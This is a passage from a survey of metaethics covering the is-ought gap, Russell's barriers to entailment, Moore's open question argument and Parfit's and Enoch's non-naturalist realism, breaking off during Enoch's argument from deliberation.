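The theorem holds only for logics without principles that connect "ought" with what is possible or necessary, such as the principle that whatever ought to be done can be done. Schurz also shows that if we add the most plausible of these principles, some "ought" conclusions follow from facts, but only where the corresponding "is" follows too. In such a logic, if it is necessary that everyone dies, then everyone ought to die. But it also follows that everyone does die, so the "ought" gives nobody any guidance.

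Pigden accepts the proofs but admits that Schurz's approach could revive the argument for non-cognitivism, which would be a problem for him because he is an error theorist. If "ought" is a logical operator, conservativeness doesn't apply to it and so cannot explain why facts never support one action over another. Pigden sketches another explanation on his opponents' behalf. In deontic logic, whether something ought to happen depends on what happens in ideal possible worlds, not in the actual one. We can't infer which worlds are ideal from a description of how things are, so we can't infer what ought to happen either. According to the revived argument, the best explanation of why "ought" works this way might be that moral judgements serve to prescribe how things should be, not to describe how they are.

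Pigden says that this gives him reason to dislike Schurz's approach but not to reject it. He rejects it because he doesn't believe in deontic logic. A principle of logic has to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample is enough to show that a principle isn't part of logic. In Greek tragedy, Orestes ought to kill Clytemnestra, because she murdered his father, and ought not to kill her, because she is his mother. Perhaps no one is ever really in such a position, but we can understand the story, and this is enough to show that logic alone doesn't rule out conflicting duties.

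Some deontic logicians allow for such conflicts but accept the principle that if someone has conflicting duties, everything is obligatory. Pigden replies that Orestes had conflicting duties but no duty to tap-dance through Mycenae singing sea shanties. Most systems also make it obligatory that the truths of logic hold, which he thinks borders on nonsense. He also rejects the principle that if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both. He says he ought to be a better father, husband, philosopher, teacher and athlete, and that he could manage any one of these, but nobody could manage them all. The principle that "ought" implies "can" conflicts with Luther's belief that God's law forbids acts people cannot avoid, which may be wrong but is not self-contradictory.

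These examples seem to show that the standard principles are not truths of logic. It doesn't yet follow that "ought" has no logic at all. Logicians also disagree about the rules for "if", and Pigden allows that the correct logic for such words might be weaker than classical logic, but he doesn't conclude that "if" has no logic. Singer would rather not give up deontic logic to save Hume's law, especially since linguists have made progress by treating "ought" as the same kind of word as "must" and "can". Cognitivists would be better off if they could resist the revived argument without having to win this dispute.

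### Russell's barriers

The philosopher Gillian Russell has shown how they might do so. In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), she compares the law with four other "barriers to entailment", most of which philosophers regard as platitudes. Premises about particular things don't entail that everything is a certain way. Premises about the past and present don't entail anything about the future. Premises about how things are don't entail how they must be. And premises without words like "I" and "here" don't entail conclusions that depend on who is speaking or where.

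All of these face the same problem as Hume's law. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's 2023 book of that title, gives an example about the Apostles, a Cambridge society. If Moore was an Apostle, it follows that either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were. As with the tea, we get a counterexample whether we treat that conclusion as being about a particular person or about all the spies. But nobody concludes that facts about Moore can tell us about every spy. Russell thinks that there is some truth in all five barriers and that a good repair should cover them all.

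Russell's method uses models, which are complete imaginary specifications of what there is and what is true. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every model in which its premises are true. For sentences containing "ought", a model includes a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a selection of "superb" worlds. Something ought to be the case if it is the case in all the superb worlds. Russell links each barrier to a particular kind of change to a model, which can make one kind of sentence false while leaving another kind true.

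| Kind of conclusion | Change to the model | A sentence that the change can make false | A sentence that stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Add more individuals | All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia | Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia |
| About the future | Swap the actual future for another possible one | There will be a climate catastrophe | Moore was an Apostle |
| About what must be so | Add more possible worlds | Tea-drinking must be common in England | Tea-drinking is common in England |
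| About the speaker or place | Change who is speaking, or where | I am the angry god | The generous god lives on the tallest mountain |
| Normative | Change which worlds are superb | All New Zealanders ought to be shot | Tea-drinking is common in England |

In an earlier version, by Russell and Greg Restall, a sentence counted as normative only if *every* model in which it is true has a variation in which it is false. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, found two problems. The first is that the law came out false. "Necessary" counts as a descriptive word, but anything necessary is the case in every possible world, including all the morally satisfactory ones, so it is obligatory by the definition of "ought".

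Vranas thought the second problem was more serious. "Every citizen ought to vote" is clearly a moral sentence, but it did not count as normative for Restall and Russell, because it is automatically true in a model without citizens and no change in the moral standards can make it false there. Their law therefore did not forbid deriving it from facts. They could have replied that no law should forbid this, because "No one is a citizen" does entail "Every citizen ought to vote". But Vranas pointed out that it also entails "Every citizen ought to murder". He concluded that a good version of the law should cover such sentences and make an exception only for vacuous derivations.

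Russell changed both the definition and the law. In the 2022 paper, a sentence is *breakable* by a kind of change if there is *at least one* model in which it is true and a changed version of that model in which it is false. If there is no such pair of models, the change *preserves* the sentence. A sentence is normative if a change in the superb worlds can break it. "Every citizen ought to vote" is now normative, because it is breakable in models that have citizens. The general theorem, which covers all five barriers, is this:

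*If a kind of change preserves the premises and can break the conclusion, then the premises do not entail the conclusion, unless the conclusion is true in every changed version of every model in which the premises are true.*

The proof is short. Suppose the "unless" condition is not met. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and a changed version of it in which the conclusion is false. Since the change preserves the truth of the premises, the changed version is a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument is therefore not valid.

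Russell motivates the "unless" condition with a story from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods, one angry and one generous, live on different mountains. Each knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", but neither can deduce "I am the angry god" from these truths. From the premise that all gods live on mountains, though, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain". The truth of this conclusion can generally depend on who says it, but if the premise is true, the conclusion is true whoever says it.

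The principle that ought implies can provides a similar case. By this principle, if nobody can do a certain thing, it is not the case that anyone ought to do it. George Mavrodes offered this inference as a counterexample to Hume's law in 1964. On Russell's account the inference is valid but meets the "unless" condition, because if the thing happens in no possible world, it happens in no superb world, whichever worlds we select as superb. The condition also covers Vranas's case of necessity.

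It covers Prior's first tea argument too. The conclusion is normative, but as long as tea-drinking is common in England, no change in the superb worlds makes it false. In his second tea argument, the premises taken together are already normative. In some models, both are true only because all New Zealanders are shot in the superb worlds, and if we select other worlds as superb, the second premise becomes false.

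The "unless" condition makes the theorem weaker than it first appears. If changing the superb worlds preserves the premises, and the premises entail the conclusion, then the conclusion is true after every such change. So *every* valid argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion meets the condition. Russell has shown that in any such argument the conclusion must be true, given the premises, whatever the moral standards are. She has not shown that there are no such arguments, or even that they are rare. Her result is still useful, because moralists nearly always want conclusions that rule out some moral standards. For example, someone who concludes from the illness downstream that the factory ought to stop polluting the river is ruling out the standards of a person who doesn't mind if other people fall ill. There is a model with all the same facts and those standards, so the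 argument is not valid.

Russell's 2023 book contains several versions of each barrier, with somewhat different conditions. As Pigden reports, her version of Hume's law there keeps the "unless" condition, but the versions for universality and time work differently. In the universality version, consistent premises about particular things do not entail a conclusion if adding it makes the whole set universal. "Moore was an Apostle" doesn't become universal when we add "Either Moore was an Apostle or all the Cambridge spies were", because introducing more spies can't make this pair of sentences false. So this example is not a counterexample. The law about the future has the same form.

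Pigden calls the book brilliant and accepts the proofs, though he has a rival account and says he will publish his criticisms later. He argues that Russell's result gives non-cognitivists no support. Facts don't entail an "ought" for essentially the same reason that the past doesn't entail the future, and nobody thinks the barrier between past and future shows that claims about the future lack truth values. (Some philosophers deny that such claims are already true or false, but for other reasons.) He also denies that the law conflicts with supervenience, the claim that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect.

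The comparison also helps answer the argument that Pigden feared from Schurz. Russell treats "ought" as a logical operator, and she agrees that the truth of "ought" sentences depends on worlds other than the actual one. But the truth of "must" sentences does too, and the truth of "will" sentences depends on times other than the present. If this showed that "ought" prescribes rather than describes, a similar conclusion should follow for "must" and "will", and hardly anyone would accept it. Non-cognitivists could still say that the superb worlds are special because only our attitudes select them. That may be so, but it is a claim about what makes a world superb, and they would need to support it with something other than the logical gap.

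Russell's explanation therefore seems safer than Pigden's, because cognitivists can use it whether or not deontic logic is genuine logic. She also objects that Pigden's notion of logic is too narrow for this debate. For example, "possibly it is raining" follows from "it is raining", even though "possibly" is missing from the premise. Pigden's explanation is still simpler if he is right about "ought". On either account, we can explain the logical version of Hume's law without saying what moral judgements are.

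### What logic does not explain

Both explanations are compatible with a definition of "ought". Pigden's test doesn't depend on what non-logical words mean, so there would be a logical gap even if "wrong" were as definable as "bachelor". Russell's models likewise allow any selection of superb worlds, regardless of what makes people happy in them. An analytic naturalist who defines "wrong" in terms of lost happiness could insist that only the happiest possible worlds can be superb. The facts would then determine which worlds are superb, so no permissible change in the selection alone could make a true "ought" sentence false. Russell notes that changing the logic may change which sentences belong to which class, though the theorem stays true. In the naturalist's logic it would stay true because "ought" sentences would count as descriptive. So neither proof is evidence against the naturalist's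 definition.

Pigden accepts this. If we add a definition of "wrong" to the premises, the word is no longer new in the conclusion, and the argument can be valid without violating the logical version of Hume's law. A definition only records how people use a word, so a naturalist with a correct one could derive a substantial moral conclusion from the facts and that definition alone. Prior had once thought that the logical gap refuted such naturalists more thoroughly than Moore had. Pigden replies that the gap on its own seems far too weak to refute them.

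The conceptual gap is the one that would stop the naturalist, but it also needs to be stated more carefully. No truth of meaning takes us from non-moral descriptions to a moral conclusion unless it uses a word that already has moral content. An example that Singer discusses, and that Russell credits to the philosopher Gideon Rosen, shows why this qualification is needed. Let "to flurg" mean to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. If Lauren is in front of children, it follows from the meaning of the word that she ought not to flurg. This looks like an analytic bridge principle, since it connects a plain fact about where Lauren is with a claim about what she ought to do. Singer thinks that ordinary words like "obnoxious" work in a similar way. But the meaning of "flurg" already contains an "ought", and Lauren cannot tell what to avoid unless she knows what people ought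 not to do in front of children.

If that claim is true, then "ought" differs from "hedgehog". Pigden thinks "hedgehog" means the same as the zoologists' name for the species, so a definition can take us from a statement in zoological terms to a conclusion about hedgehogs. Some philosophers have tried to define "ought" in non-moral terms, but nobody has found a definition that others generally accept. John Searle argued in the 1960s that an "ought" follows from the fact that someone has made a promise. The conservativeness of logic cannot explain why such definitions are so hard to find, since it applies equally to words that have definitions and words that don't. Stevenson's theory of emotive meaning would explain the difficulty. Cognitivists therefore need either another explanation of why there seem to be no analytic bridge principles or a convincing example of one.

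## Moore's open question argument

If "good" had a correct definition in non-moral terms, we could use it to deduce moral conclusions from facts. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that "good" has no such definition. His evidence was that, for any proposed definition, people who understand all the words can still ask whether the things it describes are good. Moore was a cognitivist, so he could not explain this by saying that moral judgements express attitudes. He thought instead that "good" names a property of its own, which we cannot describe in other terms.

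### What Moore meant by a definition

Moore is interested in definitions that list the parts that make something up, not in dictionary definitions. We can define a horse in this sense because it has legs, a head, a heart and so on, arranged in a certain way. We can even explain a chimaera to someone who has never seen one, by saying that it has a lioness's head and body, a goat's head growing from its back and a snake for a tail. But nobody could explain yellow this way to someone who had never seen it, because yellow has no parts. Moore thinks that goodness, like yellow, cannot be defined because it has no parts.

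Moore thinks we can say which things are good, and that doing so is the main business of ethics. An orange is yellow, but nobody supposes that "yellow" therefore means "orange". Similarly, a hedonist can hold that pleasure is good, and even that nothing else is, without holding that "good" means "pleasant". Sinclair (2019) says in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics* that Moore thought Henry Sidgwick was a hedonist of this careful kind. He still rejected Sidgwick's hedonism, because it left out the value of beauty.

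### The argument

If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and nobody who understood the words could doubt the answer. But people do doubt whether pleasant things are good. They may wonder, for example, whether a torturer's pleasure in his work is good at all. Moore asks his readers to attend to what they are thinking when they ask whether pleasure is good, and expects them to find that they are not "merely wondering whether pleasure is pleasant". So "good" does not mean "pleasant".

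Moore thinks this experiment will work for any definition. He also tries it on the more complicated definition of good as what we desire to desire. If that were right, asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and nobody has anything so complicated in mind. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces this definition to Bertrand Russell, who defended it in an 1897 paper to the Apostles. The Apostles were a secret society, which would explain why Moore doesn't name Russell.

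Pigden finds three premises in the argument:

1. For any natural or metaphysical description X, "Are X things good?" is an open question, because understanding the words is not enough to tell someone that the answer is yes.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. The meaning of a predicate is the property it stands for, so predicates with different meanings stand for different properties.

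The first two premises imply that "good" does not mean the same as any natural or metaphysical description, which is the conceptual gap. Together with the third, they imply that goodness is not identical with any natural or metaphysical property, which includes the metaphysical gap.

Moore uses "metaphysical" for descriptions that refer to something beyond the world we can perceive, such as "commanded by God". Someone may be certain that God commands a thing and still ask whether it is good. If she decides that it is, she has learned more than that God commands it. Moore's argument therefore counts against theological definitions of "good" as much as against definitions in terms of pleasure or evolution.

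Moore also argues that goodness is *simple*. If it were not, "good" would either stand for something complex or mean nothing. If it stood for something complex, a definition could list the parts, but the open question seems to rule out every such definition. And "good" must mean something, since everybody understands the question "Is this good?" Simplicity does not by itself make goodness non-natural. Moore believes that pleasure cannot be defined either, yet he regards it as a natural property. He distinguishes goodness from pleasure on the ground that we can ask whether pleasure is good.

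### The naturalistic fallacy and Hume's law

Moore called the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property the "naturalistic fallacy". The name is misleading, because theologians can make the same mistake and because it need not involve any reasoning. Many people now use the phrase for something else, the inference from "is" to "ought". A short argument shows the difference:

1. Listening to music is pleasant.
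2. Whatever is pleasant is good.
3. So listening to music is good.

According to the logical version of Hume's law, it does not follow from the fact that listening to music is pleasant that listening to music is good. It does follow if we add the premise that whatever is pleasant is good, and the law permits this because the added premise is already moral. Moore does not object to this inference either. He thinks that the added premise may be true or false but that it cannot be a definition. A hedonist therefore commits a fallacy in Moore's sense if she says that this is what "good" means, even if she never infers anything from her definition, but not if she puts the premise forward as a moral principle.

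So Moore and Hume could each be right or wrong independently of the other. A correct definition of "good" in terms of pleasure would refute Moore, but it would leave the logical version of Hume's law intact, just as the definition of "bachelor" does.

Sinclair reports that in the late 1950s and 1960s philosophers such as MacIntyre and Searle often treated the naturalistic fallacy as what Hume had warned against. Moore never mentions Hume in *Principia*, and he writes almost entirely about "good" rather than "ought". But he is partly to blame for the confusion, because in one passage he says that anyone who infers "This is good in itself" from a claim about the nature of reality commits the fallacy. The two are also connected, since a person who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will readily infer that something is good because it is pleasant. But people can also hastily infer values from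 facts without any view about what "good" means.

The confusion helped non-cognitivists most. They were already associated with the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", so when Moore was taken to be defending the same claim, his arguments seemed to support them. But Moore was a realist, and cognitivists had accepted an inferential gap between "is" and "ought" long before him. Pigden says that Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century rationalist, was perhaps the first to see that duties do not follow from God's will alone. Thomas Reid, who also thought that moral judgements describe facts, readily accepted Hume's remark.

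### Definitions that are meant to guide action

Moore has another argument that is easy to mistake for the open question argument. Pigden calls it the Barren Tautology Argument and says that Moore took it from Sidgwick. Russell gave a clear example. Some evolutionary moralists say that "good" means "more evolved", and then tell us to prefer the more evolved because it is better. If their definition were correct, they would be saying only that the more evolved is more evolved, which is no reason to prefer it. They want their principle to be both true by definition and a guide to what we should pursue, but it cannot be both.

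Here the word "fallacy" seems fair. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, reads Moore this way, as exposing an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism. The objection does not apply to anyone who does not use a definition as advice. Pigden mentions theories like those of Hobbes and Locke, on which acting rightly consists in obeying some authority. Their defenders can admit that "It is right to obey the authority" is a tautology, because they offer fear of punishment as the motive for obedience. Nor does the objection apply to the definition of virtue as whatever a suitable spectator would approve of, since its purpose is to explain what virtue is. Russell's definition was also meant as an explanation. If we desire what we desire to desire, as we often do, it explains why we are motivated to pursue what we think good.

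Moore needed the open question argument to refute these theories. Pigden speculates that Moore invented it to deal with Russell. The dates are awkward for this, because Russell gave his paper before Moore wrote the 1898 draft of his book, which contains only hints of the argument. But Moore may have taken a while to notice that his older argument did not work against Russell.

### Moore's explanation of the conceptual gap

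If Moore is right, there are no analytic bridge principles because "good" names a property distinct from any we can describe in non-moral terms. Goodness can still depend on the facts. In an unfinished preface to a second edition, Moore says that whether a thing is good depends only on its intrinsic nature. If enjoying a beautiful painting is good, for instance, then another experience exactly like it must be good too. Sinclair adds that Moore seems to have accepted necessary connections between natural properties and goodness, though not ones that hold by definition.

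Moore can say that certain experiences are necessarily good even though no definition of "good" mentions them. Similarly, many philosophers think that nothing can be both red and green all over, although we do not define "red" as "not green". On Moore's view, moral principles are necessary truths that connect two different properties. Someone who knew such a principle could use it to infer that a particular thing is good, but she could not have learned the principle from logic or from the meanings of the words.

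It is harder to say how anyone could learn what is good in itself. Moore holds that no evidence can be given for such claims. He thinks we have to imagine the thing existing alone and judge whether that would be good. *A Moorean 'Open Question' Argument* (2021) suggests that Moore was trying to draw attention to our acquaintance with goodness itself, and that he could do this even if the argument failed. If we are acquainted with goodness as we are with yellow, Moore's explanation is quite natural. But someone who looks inward and finds only approval will not be persuaded.

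Treating simplicity as the explanation has another problem. Moore thinks that innumerable notions are simple, including yellow and pleasure. If "good" cannot be defined only because it stands for something simple, the gap gives us no more reason to set morality apart from the natural world than the indefinability of "yellow" gives us to set colours apart. Moore also needs the claim that goodness is not a natural property, for which he relies on the premise that different meanings imply different properties.

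### Does the argument beg the question?

In 1939 William Frankena objected that Moore assumes what he is trying to prove. As Sinclair explains, we might call a question open when the meanings of its words do not settle it. But a hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" thinks the meanings do settle whether pleasure is good, so she will deny that the question is open. To convince her that it is open, Moore would first have to persuade her to give up her definition.

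This objection succeeds against that account of openness, but there are other accounts. Sinclair prefers one suggested by Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton, who say that a question is open if we can easily imagine what it would be like to dispute the answer. The hedonist can hardly deny that whether pleasure is good is open in this sense, since she has probably spent years disputing it. She can accept this without giving up her definition, so Moore no longer begs the question against her. Pigden also thinks Frankena's charge is mistaken.

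However, Moore now needs the separate premise that competent speakers can recognise when two expressions mean the same. Without it, the hedonist can say that people dispute her definition only because they do not understand their own concept well enough. As Sinclair notes, Moore also generalises from the few definitions he tests to the conclusion that none will ever pass. That would be reasonable if those definitions were a fair sample, but naturalists have since proposed much more elaborate ones.

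### The paradox of analysis

Many people use the word "circle" correctly for years before they learn from a definition that a circle consists of all the points on a flat surface at the same distance from a centre. If Moore were right that competent speakers can always recognise sameness of meaning, this would be impossible, because any correct definition would already be obvious to them. This problem is known as the paradox of analysis. It was especially awkward for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts and presumably hoped to learn something from it. Pigden concludes that competent speakers can't always recognise sameness of meaning, so an open question does not prove that a definition is wrong.

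Pigden nevertheless thinks that a weaker argument works. If some competent speakers are convinced that a thing could fit a definition of "good" without being good, this is evidence against the definition, though not proof, because our intuitions about what we can conceive imperfectly reflect our grasp of our concepts. Strandberg (2004), in *In Defence of the Open Question Argument*, also treats the argument as evidential, and directs it only at the view that moral properties are analytically reducible to non-moral ones. He claims that the argument gives the best explanation of how we respond to such questions.

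Pigden applies the weaker argument to a refined form of Russell's definition, which David Lewis defended in 1989. According to Lewis, something is valuable if we would desire to desire it under ideal conditions. But Martin Luther, who thought human nature was thoroughly corrupt, would have found it ridiculous to take even our best desires as a guide to the good, and he could have said so without contradicting himself.

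Lewis challenges anyone who thinks this to fill in the details. When we try to name something that people would wrongly value under ideal conditions, such as dominating others, we usually find that better people would not want to value it. Pigden finds his details in science fiction, where aliens often regard humans as a savage species that will ruin every planet it reaches. We can at least conceive that the aliens are right and that our extinction would be good. But ideal humans would still want humanity to survive, and they would not want to lose that desire. So we can conceive of something being good even though ideal people would not value it, which is some evidence against Lewis's definition.

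Lewis could reply that we sympathise with the aliens only because we briefly imagine having their desires, so it is hard to know how strong the story is as evidence. People's doubts are better evidence against defining "good" as "pleasant", because that definition is too short to confuse them, whereas someone who hesitates over a long definition may just have lost track of it. The weaker argument therefore works best against simple definitions, which few naturalists still defend, and worst against complicated ones. Pigden accepts that we have to apply it to one definition at a time, and that some definition might survive.

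### From meanings to properties

Even if Moore has shown that "good" does not mean the same as any natural description, he still has to show that goodness is not a natural property. Moore thought the second claim followed from the first, because he took the meaning of a word to be the thing it refers to. Hardly anyone now accepts this theory of meaning, because terms like "water" and "H2O" refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. Pigden credits Bob Durrant with pointing out in 1970 that Moore's argument depends on the theory.

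Moore's own comparison with yellow illustrates the difficulty. He says that certain vibrations of light correspond to yellow but cannot be what we *mean* by "yellow", since we noticed the colour long before anyone knew about the vibrations. This is a good reason to deny that "yellow" means the same as a description of the vibrations, but not to deny that physicists could discover what yellow is. A naturalist can hope for a similar discovery about goodness.

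Moore's defenders can either look for a better argument that moral properties are different in kind from natural ones, as Derek Parfit did, or settle for the claim about meaning. According to *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy*, philosophers agree that Moore did not refute every form of naturalism, but they often accept the open question argument against analytic naturalism. Settling for the claim about meaning would still give Moore the conceptual gap that the conceptual version of Hume's law needs, but it would leave him without an argument for the distinct property that was supposed to explain the gap.

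### How non-cognitivists took over the argument

When Moore argued that "good" must stand for something simple, the only alternatives he considered were that it stands for something complex or that it means nothing. He overlooked the possibility that it has a meaning but does not stand for a property. The emotivists Ayer and Stevenson took this view. According to Sinclair, they agreed with Moore that nobody can define "good" in natural or metaphysical terms, but thought that he posited too much in his metaphysics and did not sufficiently explain how anyone could know what is good.

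They could explain the open question without his property. If "good" expresses approval, then a person who asks whether pleasure is good is at least partly asking whether to approve of it. She may know that an experience is pleasant, and everything else about it, without having made up her mind. Sinclair calls this a "practical" version of the argument, and Hare used a similar one. On this version, the question stays open because moral words have a bearing on action that descriptions lack. (Whether the gap really has to do with motivation is a separate dispute.)

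The same evidence therefore fits both Moore's view and Stevenson's. Both expect people to doubt any definition of "good", Moore because he believes that the word names a different property from the one in the definition, and Stevenson because he believes that it does something other than name a property. A Cornell realist would also expect this doubt, because people can doubt a true identity, as they can doubt that water is H2O until they learn some chemistry.

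Non-cognitivists also take a risk in relying on Moore's test, since others can apply it to them. "I approve of this, but is it good?" sounds like a sensible question. Stevenson can answer that "good" expresses approval rather than reporting it, so he never said that "this is good" means "I approve of this." But Sinclair notes that critics have aimed a similar argument at non-cognitivist accounts of moral attitudes. If an emotivist says that judging something good consists in having a certain kind of approval, we can apparently still ask whether a person with that approval thinks the thing good or merely likes it very much. The emotivist can fairly reply that a correct account of an attitude need not be obvious, but naturalists give the same reply to Moore.

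In *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) applies the test to every kind of cognitivism. He asks us to suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, and that we know this. He claims that there is another property, much like "ought" but with different standards, by which we "twin-ought" not to kill. Someone could know all the facts about both and still wonder which to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also twin-ought to do what we twin-ought to do. He concludes that no knowledge of moral facts, whether natural or non-natural, settles what to do. He thinks the only people who avoid the problem are non-cognitivists who treat "What ought I to do?" as the question of what to do, which a person answers by forming an intention.

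A cognitivist could reply that knowing what we ought to do just *is* having settled the matter. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is a factual relation, it too has a twin version, and we can ask which to go by, and that if it is a practical commitment, the non-cognitivist was right that something other than a belief closes the question.

But cognitivists can accept much of this. They never said that a belief is an intention, and a woman who says "I know I ought to resign, but shall I?" may understand her duty and only need to make up her mind. Her question also creates a difficulty for the non-cognitivists whom Clarke-Doane has in mind. If asking what she ought to do were the same as asking what to do, she would have nothing left to ask. They have to say that she is using "ought" in a weaker, factual sense, much as Hare did about people who do not act on their moral judgements. Clarke-Doane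 grants that realism may well be true. His argument makes it less clear why the moral facts should matter to someone deciding what to do, but whether her moral judgements are beliefs is a separate question.

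## Non-naturalist realism in Parfit and Enoch

Moore thought that goodness could not be a natural property because "good" does not mean the same as any natural description. That does not follow, since words with different meanings can refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Derek Parfit and David Enoch reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think that if we consider what it is for an act to be wrong, or for someone to have a reason to act, we can see that such facts are too different from natural facts to be natural facts themselves. On their view, no "ought" follows from an "is" because we use the two words to state different kinds of fact.

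### Facts that are "just too different"

Enoch calls his view robust realism. He holds that there are normative truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and that these are not natural truths. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) he writes that normative facts are "just too different from natural ones to be a subset thereof". According to *The limits of the just-too-different argument* (Francén and Moberger 2024), Enoch concedes that this intuition is more or less his whole case against naturalism.

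The intuition concerns a particular kind of authority. A sociologist could tell us everything there is to know about the rule against eating peas with a knife, including who follows it and what happens to those who don't. But the requirement not to torture people seems to apply to us whatever our society's rules are, and to matter in a way that table manners don't.

Parfit describes this authority in terms of reasons, which he takes to be facts that count in favour of doing something. A person's reasons may not match his beliefs. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, gives the example of someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. Parfit thinks that reasons don't depend on desires either, so even a man who did not care about pain on future Tuesdays would have a reason to avoid it.

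Francén and Moberger set out the argument that Parfit and Enoch share:

1. Normative facts are just too different from natural facts.
2. If normative facts are just too different from natural facts, they are not natural facts.
3. Therefore normative facts are not natural facts.

In the first premise, "natural facts" has to mean uncontroversial examples, such as facts about electric charge or about what people want. If it covered all natural facts, the premise would assume that normative facts are not among them. "Too different" means that normative facts belong in another fundamental category. If it meant only "not identical", the premise would again assume the conclusion.

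### The Normativity Objection

Parfit tries to say more about why we should trust the intuition. In *On What Matters* (2011) he grants that naturalists need not define "ought" in natural terms, and that science can discover identities that our concepts leave open. But he thinks our concepts also rule some identities out. *The World is Not Enough* (Howard and Laskowski 2019) quotes his main example, heat. Before modern physics, people's concept of heat allowed that heat might turn out to be the energy of moving molecules, or a substance, as the phlogiston theory claimed, but not a shade of blue or a medieval king. Similarly, someone who claims that rivers are sonnets can't defend the claim by saying it wasn't meant as a definition.

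Parfit calls his argument the Normativity Objection. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Some identities are impossible because of the concepts involved, even if nobody puts them forward as definitions. Rivers could not be sonnets.
2. The concept of a normative fact, such as the fact that we have a decisive reason to do something, rules out in this way, though less obviously, that it is any natural fact.
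3. Therefore normative facts are not natural facts.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. David Copp, a naturalist, accepts that our concept of rightness rules out rightness being a rocket or a yellow rose. But his own theory is that acting rightly consists, roughly, in conforming to standards that enable societies to meet their needs. This theory may be false, but it isn't absurd in the way the rocket theory is. So the absurd examples don't show that the concept rules out every natural property.

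Bedke (2020) thinks, in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, that Parfit repeats Moore's mistake. If our concepts don't imply that rightness is a certain natural property, it doesn't follow that they rule this out. The concept of water doesn't imply that water is H2O, but it doesn't rule this out either.

Howard and Laskowski believe critics have dismissed Parfit too quickly. They point out that we know without any investigation that rightness is not a yellow rose. Some naturalists seem to treat "rightness" like a name, whose meaning is the thing it refers to. But if all you know about Bill is that somebody loves Bill, you can't rule out that Bill is a yellow rose, since people can name their roses. If "rightness" worked like that, we would have to investigate whether rightness is a rose. So naturalists have to admit that the concept tells us something about what rightness could be.

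This is a good point against a crude theory of meaning, but it doesn't establish Parfit's second premise. A naturalist can say that we associate "rightness" with a description, such as *the kind of action that a fully informed observer would want to perform*. This excludes roses, which are not a kind of action, but still leaves many natural properties as candidates.

Howard and Laskowski have an answer, which Bedke reports. Suppose that we ought always to maximise happiness. It seems we can know, just by understanding this principle, that its truth doesn't depend on today being Monday or on our being in Chicago. They think the same holds for any other natural fact, so basic moral principles, like truths of arithmetic, don't depend on how the world happens to be. Bedke replies that this wouldn't rule out naturalism even if it were true. Something is luminous if and only if it radiates light,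 and this doesn't depend on what happens in Chicago either, but being luminous may well be the same property as radiating light.

### The Triviality Objection

In a second argument, Parfit grants for the sake of argument that a normative property could be a natural one, and asks what anyone would learn from being told so. A naturalist might claim, for example, that being what we ought to do is the same property as maximising happiness.

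1. If this kind of naturalism is true, some statement that identifies a normative property with a natural one is true, and it also tells us something substantive about what we ought to do.
2. To tell us something substantive about what we ought to do, a statement has to tell us that acts with some natural property also have a *different* property, that of being what we ought to do.
3. If the identity statement is true, there is no different property for these acts to have.
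4. So no identity statement can be both true and substantive in this way, and this kind of naturalism is false.

A naturalist can reply that "water is H2O" was informative even though water and H2O are the same substance. A non-naturalist can answer that it was informative because it connected different properties. People learned that the stuff with a certain molecular structure is also the stuff that fills lakes and quenches thirst. To explain in the same way why it is informative that rightness is maximising happiness, the naturalist would have to find some further property of acts that maximise happiness. If that property is normative, the same question arises about it, and if it isn't, a non-naturalist will say that we still haven't learned what we ought to do.

 

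This answer may be too strong. Someone who has resolved to do whatever is right and then learns that rightness is maximising happiness has learned which acts to choose. Parfit would say that she has learned this only if being right is something more than maximising happiness, but the naturalist denies that it is.

Väyrynen (2021), in *Normative Naturalism on Its Own Terms*, rejects Parfit's assumption that a naturalist must be able to pick out each normative property in non-normative words. Naturalism is a claim about what normative properties are, and Väyrynen sees no reason why we should have non-normative words for them. Similarly, someone can think that mental states are physical without thinking that the language of physics could describe each of them. If wrongness has effects in the world, for example, that might be enough to make it natural. A naturalist of this kind doesn't have to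 defend any informative identity statement and can accept the conceptual gap.

Parfit can reply that most naturalists do offer such statements, as Copp does, and that those who don't still need a reason to call wrongness natural. Väyrynen accepts the second point. He mentions causal role, openness to empirical evidence and a place in the best scientific account of the world as possible reasons, and he admits that each is controversial. His reply therefore answers the Triviality Objection for some naturalists but is not an argument for naturalism.

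### Enoch's argument from deliberation

The intuition is meant to show that normative facts, if there are any, are not natural. Enoch has a separate argument that there are some. It resembles a common argument for believing in electrons, which is that our best explanations require them. Enoch thinks we can also be justified in believing in something because *deliberation* requires it.

Imagine a woman deciding whether to leave her job to look after her father. She isn't in the position of a shopper picking one of two identical tins of soup. She is trying to find out what she has most reason to do, and she takes it that she could get this wrong. If she came to believe that there was no answer to find, she could still pick an option, but it would be hard for her to go on deliberating. Enoch's argument is roughly this:

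1. If we cannot rationally give up a project, we are justified in believing in whatever that project cannot do without.
2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Deliberation cannot do without irreducibly normative truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

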